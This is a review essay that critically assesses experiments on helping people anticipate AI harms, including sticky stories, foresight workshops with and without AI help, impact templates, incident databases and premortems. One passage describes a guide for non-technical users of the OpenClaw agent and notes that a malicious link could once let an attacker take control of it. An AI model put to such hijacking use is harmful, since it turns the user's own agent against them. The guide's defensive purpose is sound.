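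Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said there were none. These observations come from a single organisation, the researchers could not record the meetings, and the people observed build AI systems. Still, a deployer that sends its managers on a course and gives them a form could easily get the same result.

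Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender bias had led people to think the subject did not concern them, so they built a system that writes "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of severe and surprising harm caused by the reader's own project. In their example, a company's AI for scheduling lift repairs learns that one lift carries few passengers and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

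The experiment tested sticky stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom did not already promote responsible AI at work. Each looked for fairness-related harms in their own machine-learning project. They did the first task without stories. In the second, which covered a different kind of unfairness, some read sticky stories and others read ordinary stories of similar length that a language model had written from a simple prompt. The published averages imply groups of 16 and 13.

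| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, no story | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New subcategories added in second task | 0.54 | 1.88 |

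The paper reports that people with sticky stories spent ten times more time on the task and found about five times as many new categories and 3.5 times as many new subcategories. The raw differences are more modest. On the second task, people with sticky stories spent twice as long as the other group, so "ten times" can only refer to how much each group's time increased. They found an average of 1.38 new categories each, compared with 0.31 in the other group, which is a ratio of about 4.5 but a difference of about one category per person.

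The groups also differed before anyone had read a story. People who later saw sticky stories spent less time on the first task and named fewer categories, so more categories could count as new for them afterward. Across both tasks, people named about 2.2 categories each with sticky stories and 1.5 with ordinary ones. The difference is still worthwhile, but it amounts to 42% more categories rather than 4.5 times as many.

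Extra time could account for much of the difference. Across both tasks, the sticky-story group spent an average of 22 minutes and the other group 15.8, so both found about one category every ten minutes. On the second task alone, the sticky-story group listed slightly fewer harms per minute. These rates are rough because they are calculated from averages and the time includes reading. People also tend to run out of ideas, so keeping up the same pace for longer may show that the stories helped. Settling this would require an experiment that gives both groups the same amount of time, as Wang and colleagues did when they limited each unaided list to ten minutes.

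The ordinary-story group could have spent longer but didn't. Some skimmed the stories or left the form blank, and one asked whether copying and pasting a scenario would be enough. Sticky stories more often provoked surprise and second thoughts. One participant, who worked on code generation, had dismissed responsible AI and recorded no harms in two minutes. After reading the stories, the participant conceded that the system could be biased against code written by people who don't use English. If sticky stories work mainly by persuading reluctant people to keep thinking, they are useful in workplaces where the usual alternative is a form filled in afterwards. They might then make little difference to people who are already motivated, and the five motivated participants in this study showed no clear benefit.

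The stories stayed on the screen throughout the second task, so participants may have copied some of the additional harms from them. The experiment is direct evidence that vivid, tailored examples help practitioners name more kinds of AI harm while the examples are in front of them, but it doesn't show that they could do so for another system. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described steps such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, while the other three gave vaguer answers. But people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their answers.

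Shocking people to get their attention also has drawbacks. Some participants felt anxious or overwhelmed after using Farsight because it showed them dangers without suggesting what to do. One warned that "people have an empathy quota". A course for the employer's staff should probably spend some time on remedies, such as letting rejected applicants ask for a human review.

### Understanding a display

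Members of the public may need different help than engineers do. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) first asked 40 US adults to write to regulators about the uses, risks and benefits of facial recognition. Without help, the group came up with a total of 22 realistic uses and 18 realistic risks. Most of the risks concerned society at large, and participants barely mentioned technical failures or problems in how people use the technology.

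The Google employees, by contrast, had started with technical faults. The two tasks differed, and a letter to a regulator invites arguments about society, but the contrast still suggests that one course will not suit everyone. A software team may need to practise thinking about the people affected, while a head of personnel may need to learn how a scoring system goes wrong.

The Atlas is an interactive, illustrated guide to 138 uses of facial recognition, with the risks, benefits and possible safeguards for each. Bogucka and colleagues randomly assigned 140 US adults to use either the Atlas or a plainer dashboard modelled on an existing display of AI incidents. Of those who used the Atlas, 53% agreed that it had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32% of those who used the dashboard. Atlas users also rated their tool easier to use (68 versus 50 on a standard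 100-point scale) and spent longer exploring it.

These are opinions about a display, so they are weak evidence about how well people anticipate harms. Participants wrote one email to policymakers before seeing the display and another while using it, but the published results do not compare the number or quality of the risks in the two sets of emails. That comparison would have been better evidence because it would have shown whether a clearer display led people to name more harms, though only while they could still look at it.

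### A three-minute lesson

The largest randomised trial of instruction tested a different skill, dealing with AI-enabled deception. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, recruited 151 US adults online and gave 76 of them a three-minute lesson. It told them to think for themselves before relying on AI, check important information through a second source, consider privacy and consent, and record how they had checked. The other 75 had a lesson of the same length on ordinary computer security, such as updates, passwords and backups.

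Both groups then took the same 18-question test. The trained group got 65.3% right and the control group 57.4%, a statistically significant difference of about 1.4 questions. The matched lesson rules out the possibility that any three minutes of security advice would have done as well.

| Area | Questions | Trained group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 8 | 62.0% | 57.8% | 0.17 |
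| Integrity | 5 | 54.4% | 43.4% | 0.001 |
| Judgment | 3 | 84.7% | 76.0% | 0.064 |
| Ethical responsibility | 1 | 52.0% | 36.0% | 0.046 |
| Transparency | 1 | 84.2% | 81.3% | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lesson had no effect. Because Aydin tested five areas separately, one p-value could easily fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. Under a stricter threshold of 0.01, which accounts for the five tests, only integrity still shows a clear gain.

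For the integrity questions, people compared a claim with its source. In one example, the claim was that an organisation publishes an annual list of 50 women in AI ethics, but the number in the source was 100. The awareness questions used short factual statements, such as a report that NASA had found liquid water on Pluto. The trained group did slightly worse than the control group on three of these eight questions. The judgment questions were about suspicious emails. In one, a chief executive seemed to be asking for gift cards, and 80.3% of the trained group chose to check with the executive in person or through official channels, compared with 65.3% of the control group.

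Aydin highlights a 44.4% improvement in ethical responsibility. That figure is the relative increase from 36% to 52% on a single question, so it cannot show that people's ethical judgement improved in general. The study also tested people straight after the lesson and recorded what they said they would do rather than their actual behaviour.

The trial is only an analogy for the employer's situation. Its participants were responding to a suspicious message or doubtful claim, and the deception would hurt them personally. The head of personnel has to think of harms before anything suspicious has happened, and most of those harms would fall on applicants she has never met. A person could become very good at spotting a fake email from the chief executive and still not consider how a CV filter affects people with career gaps. The habit of checking information might help her question a vendor's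 claims, but Aydin did not test that.

The ethics question comes closest to testing whether people can foresee harms from an AI system. An AI tool has flagged eight employees as likely to click on phishing emails, and the personnel department wants to publish their names. Participants chose up to two of five responses. Aydin treated three as acceptable answers: asking the employees for consent, publishing only an anonymous count, and replacing the list with training. Among the trained participants, 22.4% chose to use the data to justify closer monitoring of those employees' emails, compared with 32.0% of the control group. However, the trained participants had just been told in the lesson to consider privacy and consent, and the question described a plan that threatened both. An employer assessing the tool before buying it would have to realise without prompting that someone might later want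 to publish the names.

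## Team workshops and classroom exercises

Participants in the Farsight and sticky stories experiments worked alone, but many organisations assess risks in meetings. Meetings pool people's ideas, but some ideas can go unsaid because people have to wait their turn to speak or are afraid of looking foolish. Structured foresight exercises give groups fixed steps to follow, partly to reduce these problems.

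### Two structured exercises

The Futures Wheel starts with a change written in the middle of a large sheet. The group asks what would happen next if the change came about and writes the answers in a ring around it. It then asks the same question about each answer to make a second ring, and again to make a third. For the employer with the CV tool, one line of the wheel might look like this:

- **Centre:** the tool scores every applicant.
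- **First ring:** busy recruiters stop reading low-scoring CVs.
- **Second ring:** people with career gaps rarely get an interview.
- **Third ring:** they stop applying, so recruiters have even fewer chances to notice the fault.

The third-ring entry is easy to miss because it describes people who never appear in the company's records. It is also less certain than the others. If each step has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the third-ring consequence has about a 22% chance of happening (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

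In the original method, a consequence goes into the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible. This rule keeps out fanciful ideas, but it could also let four managers exclude a consequence suggested by the one colleague whom such a tool once rejected.

Empathy Mapping looks at the system from one affected person's point of view. The group chooses a person and fills in what he or she sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Here is a map for a parent who applies for a job after eighteen months at home:

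| Prompt | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sees | A rejection email four minutes after applying |
| Says | "Nobody can have read it" |
| Does | Removes the dates from her CV |
| Hears | From a friend, that software scores applications |
| Thinks | The career gap must have counted against her |
| Feels | Humiliated, and unsure whom to ask |

In the last row, she has no way to challenge the decision, a harm that a list of software faults would probably leave out. However, the team imagines the entries, so if nobody in the room has had a career gap, the map may contain little more than stereotypes.

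### What structure added

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia tested both exercises in ten workshops with 54 participants in the summer of 2025. Each workshop lasted 105 minutes and covered one imaginary system. Six teams (29 people) assessed a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and four teams (25 people) assessed a medical system that monitors kidneys and helps allocate transplants.

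Every team listed possible impacts, sorted them into benefits, risks and neutral effects, and proposed safeguards against the risks. For the chatbot, two teams used the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping and two did free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas. One team in each pair had an AI assistant. The kidney teams used only the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping, again with and without the assistant. Only one team therefore tried each combination of system, method and AI help.

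All the participants had degrees, and 27 of the 29 who assessed the chatbot called themselves knowledgeable or expert in AI. Many were probably still non-experts in AI risk, but they started with much more knowledge of AI than a head of personnel would. The researchers also told them to think like the system's developers, not like an organisation that buys it.

Five raters then scored every benefit, risk and safeguard. They came from a pool of 90 online workers who used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. For risks, they scored:

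- plausibility (could this happen?)
- probability (how likely is it?)
- severity (how bad would it be?)
- uniqueness (is it specific to this use of AI?)
- novelty (is the idea mundane or imaginative?)
- engagement (is it easy to understand and apply?)

Raters scored benefits for magnitude instead of severity, and safeguards for effectiveness. They agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's W between 0.69 and 0.85, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's W compares the order in which raters place the items, so it isn't directly comparable with the very low kappas in the Farsight experiment.

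The next table gives the average scores for chatbot risks by method, combining teams with and without AI help.

| Source of the risk | Plausibility (1–5) | Probability (1–7) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form brainstorming | 3.72 | 4.63 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Empathy Mapping | 4.03 | 4.98 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 4.51 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 4.48 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
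| Futures Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 4.34 | 3.46 | 1.80 |

For chatbot risks, Empathy Mapping showed a clear advantage but the Futures Wheel mostly did not, although Govers and colleagues report one for structured methods in general. Raters found the Futures Wheel's risks slightly more severe than those from free-form brainstorming, but less plausible and less probable, especially in the outer rings. Some of that drop is expected because each outer consequence depends on the ones before it.

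The severity ranking of the two structured methods reversed for the kidney system, where raters gave the wheel's first-ring risks an average of 3.95 and the Empathy Mapping risks 3.30. There was no free-form team, so the kidney workshops cannot show whether either exercise was better than working without one. With so few teams, the reversal may also be due more to the participants than to the method.

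It is unclear whether structure produced longer lists. The paper's counts of chatbot risks total 256 when grouped by method but 176 when grouped by AI help, so the two sets apparently cover different sessions.

The workshops directly address AI harms, but they measured opinions of quality rather than accuracy. They give the employer a modest reason to try Empathy Mapping, which costs little and starts with the people untrained assessors tend to overlook.

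The methods tested did not include scenario writing, in which people write a short story about a system's future effects. Nahar and colleagues' experiment with sticky stories does not show whether scenario writing helps, because its participants read stories that a language model had written. Writing a story might require more thought than reading one, or it might use up the available time on a single harm.

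### What AI help added

The assistant ran on GPT-4.1. In trial workshops, an early version posted its own ideas every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and even patronising. The final version responded only when the team asked, and could hint at a neglected topic, suggest or refine a risk, group similar notes or find related incidents.

| Risks only | Chatbot, AI help | Chatbot, no AI help | Kidney, AI help | Kidney, no AI help |
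|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Uniqueness (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

The AI assistant helped teams much more with the chatbot than with the specialised kidney system. For the chatbot, the risks that teams identified with AI help scored significantly higher on the first four quality measures in the table, but not on uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, only uniqueness rose significantly, though raters also judged the teams' safeguards somewhat more effective with AI help (3.85 versus 3.68 out of 5).

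For the chatbot, the paper's headline figure is a 48% increase in the number of impacts listed with AI help. That total includes benefits and safeguards, and the number of risks rose by only 20%. For the kidney system, the number of risks rose by 10%, but the assistant may not have caused the increase, because the two teams with AI help had 14 members and the two without had 11. The number of risks per person was lower with AI help, at 3.3 compared with 3.8.

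Govers and colleagues suggest that AI help works best when a team knows enough to build on the suggestions. Most people have some idea of what a chatbot companion might do to a lonely user, but few know how hospitals allocate kidneys. GPT-4.1 may also have lacked relevant knowledge. It dates from April 2025 and much stronger models have replaced it, so a current assistant might do better on specialised systems.

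These comparisons also rest on very few teams, with three against three for the chatbot and two against two for the kidney system. The statistical analysis accounted for the method and the AI help, but apparently not for which team wrote each risk. One unusually able team could raise the scores of dozens of risks, and the analysis would treat each as separate evidence. The reported significance levels therefore probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

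Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. Teams mostly turned to it when they had run out of ideas or were short of time, and one participant noticed that time pressure made the team less critical of its suggestions. The researchers also observed that the risks people identified themselves more often concerned society and the long term, while those the assistant suggested mostly concerned what the model could or could not do.

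After the chatbot workshops, members of teams with AI help felt more confident about assessing risks than members of teams without it (3.80 versus 3.03 out of 5) and less anxious (1.77 versus 2.47). They were also more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend (2.74 versus 1.97), even though their teams had listed more risks, and more severe ones. Perhaps the longer list of safeguards reassured them. An employer has reason to be wary of this effect, because a safeguard proposed in a workshop doesn't protect anyone until someone puts it in place.

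No team went on to assess another system without the assistant, so the study leaves open whether anyone learned from it.

### If AI can draft the list

An employer could also ask an AI system for a list of risks before the meeting starts. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) built a system for this purpose, described in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. It begins with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and uses a language model to find other people with a stake in the product. The model then plays each of these people and lists risks in that role, after being given the risks listed by the person's neighbours in a network. One way of ranking the results favours people, such as a parent or a clinical pharmacist, who connect otherwise separate groups.

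The researchers compared the output of this AI system and two simpler ones with 244 risks from eight human workshops on chatbot companions. They found matches for 108 of the human risks (44%) and none for the other 136.

Zhou and colleagues report that their system's risks were about 1.1 points more novel, on a five-point scale, than those from a single prompt to a language model. But they scored only the risks that matched ones people had already thought of in the workshops, so the gain means that the system reproduced more of the workshops' novel ideas. A risk that only the AI found would not have been scored, so the comparison cannot show how much AI adds to a human list.

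The human list may include contributions from AI. The eight workshops come from Govers and colleagues' research, which included only five chatbot workshops without AI help, so at least three of the eight teams seem to have had some version of the assistant. If so, the 44% overlap may partly be overlap between the outputs of two AI systems.

A second experiment tested the AI list as a starting point for people. Its 40 participants were young, frequent chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds. The researchers randomly assigned 11 teams to read a report containing either risks from the human workshops or an equal number of risks from the AI system. Each team then drew a Futures Wheel.

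| Average risks per team | Human list first (5 teams) | AI list first (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams that started from the AI list found about a third more risks. They named more than twice as many social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 versus 2.4 per team), but slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 versus 1.5). The paper reports no significance test, and with 11 teams these differences could well be due to chance. The extra risks were all in the outer rings, where raters in the earlier workshops had found chatbot risks less plausible. Nobody rated the quality of the new risks.

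The wording of the reports may also explain part of the gap. Some entries in the human list were very brief, such as "Possibilities of scams". The AI list contained fuller statements, such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." Fuller statements make it easier to ask what happens next. Rewriting the human list in the same style would have made the comparison fairer, and a group with no list would have shown whether either list helped.

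If AI drafted the list of harms, people would still have to add facts about their own organisation, remove the entries that do not apply and decide who will deal with the rest. A language model can describe the usual dangers of CV filters in a minute, but its list would leave out facts specific to one company, for example that recruiters read only the top ten CVs in a busy week or that many of the best staff were hired after a career break. Zhou and colleagues intend their system as preparation for a workshop, and warn organisations not to give its output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real people.

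Teams may also benefit from thinking before they consult the assistant. Govers and colleagues argue that teams come to understand a system's consequences by working them out, and some of their participants wanted to have their own ideas first. Neither of the two workshop studies compared this order with the reverse.

### Templates and past incidents in the classroom

Many organisations will give their staff a form to fill in before they organise a workshop. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) examines how such forms affect people's thinking. In an 80-minute online class, 38 students who had already studied machine learning worked in small teams, each playing a role such as product manager or user representative. Each team filled in an impact assessment template from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs. Half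 the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed one that interviews job applicants, which is close to the employer's case.

Before and after the exercise, students chose the most urgent value for their product from a list of seven that included fairness and safety. Half changed their answer. Both times, they also wrote down the three issues that most needed attention. Some issues appeared only after the exercise, including job losses and the need for records that an auditor could check.

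Many of the new concerns came directly from the templates. Five students who had used Microsoft's template, which specifically mentions stereotyping, added it as a concern, and nobody with another template did. Several students with the US template began to worry about children, and only that template includes a question about them. These differences are the most convincing part of the study because all the students had the same practice and the same reasons to please their teacher, so neither can easily explain why their new concerns varied by template.

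A form can therefore draw attention to a harm, but the employer then depends on whoever wrote the form to ask the right questions. One student complained that the Canadian template never made the team consider which groups the system might harm most. Students also found some questions vague, and several lacked the product information they needed to answer. A deployer may well lack that information too if its vendor won't explain how the tool calculates its scores.

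Past incidents are another common teaching material. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) describe using the database in an 80-minute class. Each student looked through ten incidents and picked one, then noted who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then searched the news for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Of the 36 students who took part, 30 answered questionnaires both before the class and within three days after it.

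Two thirds of the students said the class had made them more motivated to take the course, and the rest reported no change. The students' priorities shifted towards safety and accountability, and away from fairness, privacy and transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the database's contents explain this shift. For example, it includes many accidents involving self-driving cars and few cases in which those responsible faced serious consequences. As with the templates, students seem to have worried more about whatever the material showed them. A shift away from fairness would be undesirable for staff who are about to use a CV filter, so a course for them should include incidents from recruitment.

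Nobody asked the students to list the harms of an unfamiliar system. The class therefore provides evidence about their priorities and motivation, which might help them anticipate harms, but not about how well they anticipate them. The two classroom studies also may not be independent. They come from the same university and describe very similar courses, so some students may have taken part in both.

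### Why before-and-after gains can mislead

Neither classroom study had a control group, so practice may explain some of the change. Some students would probably have given fuller answers the second time after an hour of ordinary discussion.

Students may also have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Two of the three researchers in the incident database study taught the course, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that students may have felt obliged to support their research. This affects self-reported motivation more than the naming of new harms, because a student can easily claim to be more motivated but has to think of a new harm to name one.

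A teacher could address both problems with little extra work. A random half of the class would answer the second questionnaire before the activity, and the other half after it. Everyone would have already seen the questions once, so a difference between the halves would suggest that the activity had an effect. To reduce the influence of students' wish to please, students could list harms instead of giving opinions, and outside raters could score the lists without knowing which half wrote them.

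These students all knew some machine learning, but *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) is a guide for people who may know none. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's computer, where it can open files, control a web browser and run commands. The guide explains seven risks in plain language and gives steps for reducing each. One risk was that, in some early versions, clicking a single malicious link could let an attacker take control of the agent.

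Zheng and colleagues argue that non-technical users do not recognise the danger, do not know what to do about it, and lack the skills to do it. Their guide therefore comes with a program that checks the agent's settings and helps users correct them. The program is a sensible protection, but it makes learning harder to measure, because it could make a computer safer even if the user learned nothing. If users did get better at foreseeing harm, the result would apply to the employer only by analogy, since the guide deals mainly with attacks on the user and not with harm to people such as job applicants.

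### Self-rated plans

*RiskLens* describes a tool that also draws on past incidents, but selects them for a particular product. The tool compares the product with recorded incidents on features such as technology, purpose and type of user, and shows the closest matches. It also writes scenarios of how something similar could happen again, estimates how likely and how harmful each risk is, and suggests safeguards.

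Twenty-one people with AI experience tried it in sessions of up to two hours. Each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of their plan for assessing its risks. They then explored the incidents and revised the diagram if they felt their approach had changed. On average, they rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and their own confidence. One participant's first diagram covered only technical risks, and the revised one added ethics and governance. Another relied on a "gut feeling" at first and later used the incident reports to justify the ratings.

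These examples suggest that the tool gave some people new things to consider. The self-ratings are weak evidence, because few people would revise a plan and then rate it worse, and nobody else judged the plans. There was also no control group, so people who spent the same time reading news stories about AI failures might have been just as pleased with their second drafts.

The researchers also tested how relevant the tool's matches were for later products, though not whether those matches predicted harm. They built the matching system with products and incidents recorded up to October 2024, then tried it on 150 products from the following twenty months. For each product, they had GPT-4o pick the more relevant of two incidents, the tool's top match and one found by a simpler text search. It picked the tool's match in 128 cases (85%).

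This shows that the matching still worked on newer products, as judged by GPT-4o. The same model had supplied the relevance ratings used to build the system, so it may have favoured matches that fit those ratings. In an earlier round of the test, one of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, which is reassuring, but the comparisons measured only relevance. For a digital wallet, for example, GPT-4o rated an incident in which a chatbot service had exposed users' private conversations as more relevant than a dispute over training data, but nobody checked whether the wallet later leaked any data.

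To test whether the tool improves prediction, researchers would have to ask people to predict the harms of newly launched products, with and without the tool, and then wait to see which harms occurred. Most small products never appear in an incident database, so the study would need either many products or a few that outsiders could watch closely.

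## Experiments on the premortem

A premortem costs less than most of these tools and workshops because it needs only a team, a plan and something to write on. Its inventor, the psychologist Gary Klein, described it to managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Researchers have since tried it on a lockdown plan, a torpedo upgrade and army field exercises, among other things. No published experiment appears to have tested whether it helps people foresee harms from an AI system, so the results below apply to the employer with the CV tool only by analogy.

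### The procedure

Klein's version has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of tact.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has mentioned yet, until the team has recorded them all.
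5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

At the employer, the leader might say that a year has passed and the CV tool has been a disaster. A recruiter might then write that busy managers stopped reading CVs and hired by score.

Two things might make a premortem work better than asking what could go wrong. The first is that participants treat failure as certain. Someone who likes a plan can answer "What could go wrong?" with "Not much", but not once the leader has declared the plan a failure. The second is that the exercise makes dissent safe. Criticism can look disloyal in an ordinary meeting, but everyone in a premortem is expected to find faults.

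Klein's example of dissent comes from a project to supply algorithms to military planners. One team member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein asked for comments on the day's agenda and got none. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events, but had explained them away.

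The head of personnel could run a premortem alone at her desk if it works mainly because people treat the failure as certain. If it works mainly because people feel safe voicing doubts, she needs colleagues who have been keeping doubts to themselves.

### The 30% claim

Klein supports the premortem by citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. By his account, the study found that people become 30% better able "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they use prospective hindsight, which means imagining that the event has already happened.

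In *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, Collins points out that the original study had a narrower finding. Mitchell and colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the study does not show that imagining certainty helps people identify reasons correctly.

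There is also little reason to expect imagined hindsight to make people more accurate. An investigator of a real failure has records and witnesses, but someone imagining a failure knows only what they knew before. If the extra entries on the head of personnel's list were all false alarms, the list would be 30% longer but contain no more real harms.

The claim has changed further as others have repeated it. An online textbook from the City University of New York credits the 30% gain to imagining "what could go wrong" with a decision, which is much closer to the condition that produced fewer reasons. A trainer who relied on the textbook could leave out the assumption of failure, the part of the exercise that the 1989 study supports.

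### Confidence in the plan

The best-supported effect of a premortem is lower confidence in a plan. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list.

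The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative, because in both exercises people think only about problems. The larger drop in confidence after the premortem therefore suggests that assuming failure has an effect beyond that of looking for faults. Klein helped run this test of his own method, but other researchers have also found that premortems lower confidence.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach, which gave them five days to change their password or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed from 0 to 100. Some then imagined that the plan had failed completely (a premortem), some that it had succeeded completely (a "promortem"), and the rest, the control group, did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more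 in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024), and only the premortem group differed from the control group.

This fits older research on correcting biased judgement. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed that considering any plausible alternative outcome leads people to consider several others, which makes their judgement less one-sided. People who already expect success get such an alternative from imagining failure, but mostly not from imagining success.

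In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem on the same plan, either alone or with a group discussion. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much confidence fell, but with about 20 people in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Students also have little to fear from criticising an email about passwords, so the experiment barely tests whether premortems make dissent safe. It would be much more awkward for a recruiter to question a tool that her director had just bought.

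Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody in these two studies carried out the plans, so there is no way to tell how much confidence the plans deserved. A premortem could make people doubt good plans as well as bad ones. If it lowered the head of personnel's confidence that the tool treats career gaps fairly from 90% to 60%, her Brier score on that forecast would improve from 0.81 to 0.36 if the tool proved unfair, but worsen from 0.01 to 0.16 if it proved fair.

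The drop in confidence may not last even until the end of the meeting. When the students in the lockdown study then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The increase is reasonable if the solutions are good and someone will carry them out. But an employer could finish the exercise reassured by a list of safeguards that nobody has put in place, as may have happened in the chatbot workshops with an AI assistant.

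### How many reasons, and of what kind

Listing cons is a fairly weak alternative to the premortem. Worst-case analysis is stronger because, like the premortem, it makes people picture things going badly. Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with worst-case analysis, and their results differed.

In one experiment, 72 people individually evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons for failure or the number of solutions they produced. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, either alone or in groups. This time the premortem produced more reasons for failure than worst-case analysis, and groups proposed more solutions than individuals.

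A CV tool bought from a vendor is more like the unfamiliar plan, which is mildly encouraging for the employer. People who had helped make the engineering plan might have known its weaknesses well enough for either method to bring them out. But the experiments differed in several ways, so familiarity may not explain the results.

In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons depending on the method. This may be more useful to the employer than the difference in number, because using both methods could reveal more problems than using either alone. The head of personnel could spend ten minutes on a premortem and ten on the worst case, then merge the lists. Nobody appears to have tested this combination against twenty minutes of either method.

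The date of the imagined failure may matter too. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined themselves or another person succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. The researchers concluded that whether people give lasting or temporary causes varies with the time they imagine. A premortem set next month might therefore bring out a botched installation rather than the gradual narrowing of the workforce that people might foresee over three years. The study was about personal achievement, so this is only a suggestion for how to run the exercise.

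### Whether the reasons are right

One of these experiments compared participants' reasons with what really happened. In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) tested premortems against brainstorming with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Collins describes the design in detail. The researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six, trained each team in one of the methods, and gave every team the same real case without its outcome. The case was a plan to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

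A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. They counted a risk as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both. They also checked whether each team had foreseen the "black swans" of the historical case, the damaging events that its planners had missed.

The premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were more successful at finding the black swans. This is the best evidence that a premortem can make a list of risks more accurate as well as longer, because the teams had to find risks that later proved real. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), a dissertation on the comparison, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it did not do better in all of them.

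The result has several limits:

- **One case.** Finding the few events that surprised the planners of one torpedo upgrade is a small test of recall. It does not establish precision, because a risk that did not occur in this case could still have been a sensible warning.
- **Few teams.** With four to six people in each, 101 participants make between 17 and 25 teams, or roughly ten for each method.
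- **Experienced participants.** The managers and engineers were assessing a project from a field they knew something about. A head of personnel may not know enough about scoring software to explain its imagined failure.
- **The value placed on creativity.** A plausible but obvious risk did not count as a quality risk. For an employer, discrimination against people with career gaps matters even if every specialist has heard of it.

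The comparison may also mix the effect of imagining failure with the effect of writing ideas down individually. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote down their reasons individually before discussing them, whereas brainstorming usually happens aloud. Keysor and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which found that people brainstorming in groups produce fewer unique ideas than people working alone. Silent writing might therefore account for part of the premortem's advantage. Researchers could test this by having both groups write alone first and telling only one of them that the project has failed.

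### What people do afterwards

Better lists are of little use to applicants unless the employer acts on them. The most encouraging evidence on action comes from *Premortem light* (2016), which describes an experiment where 48 military cadets, in small teams, completed six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. A later account of what appears to be the same experiment gives the number of cadets as 52.

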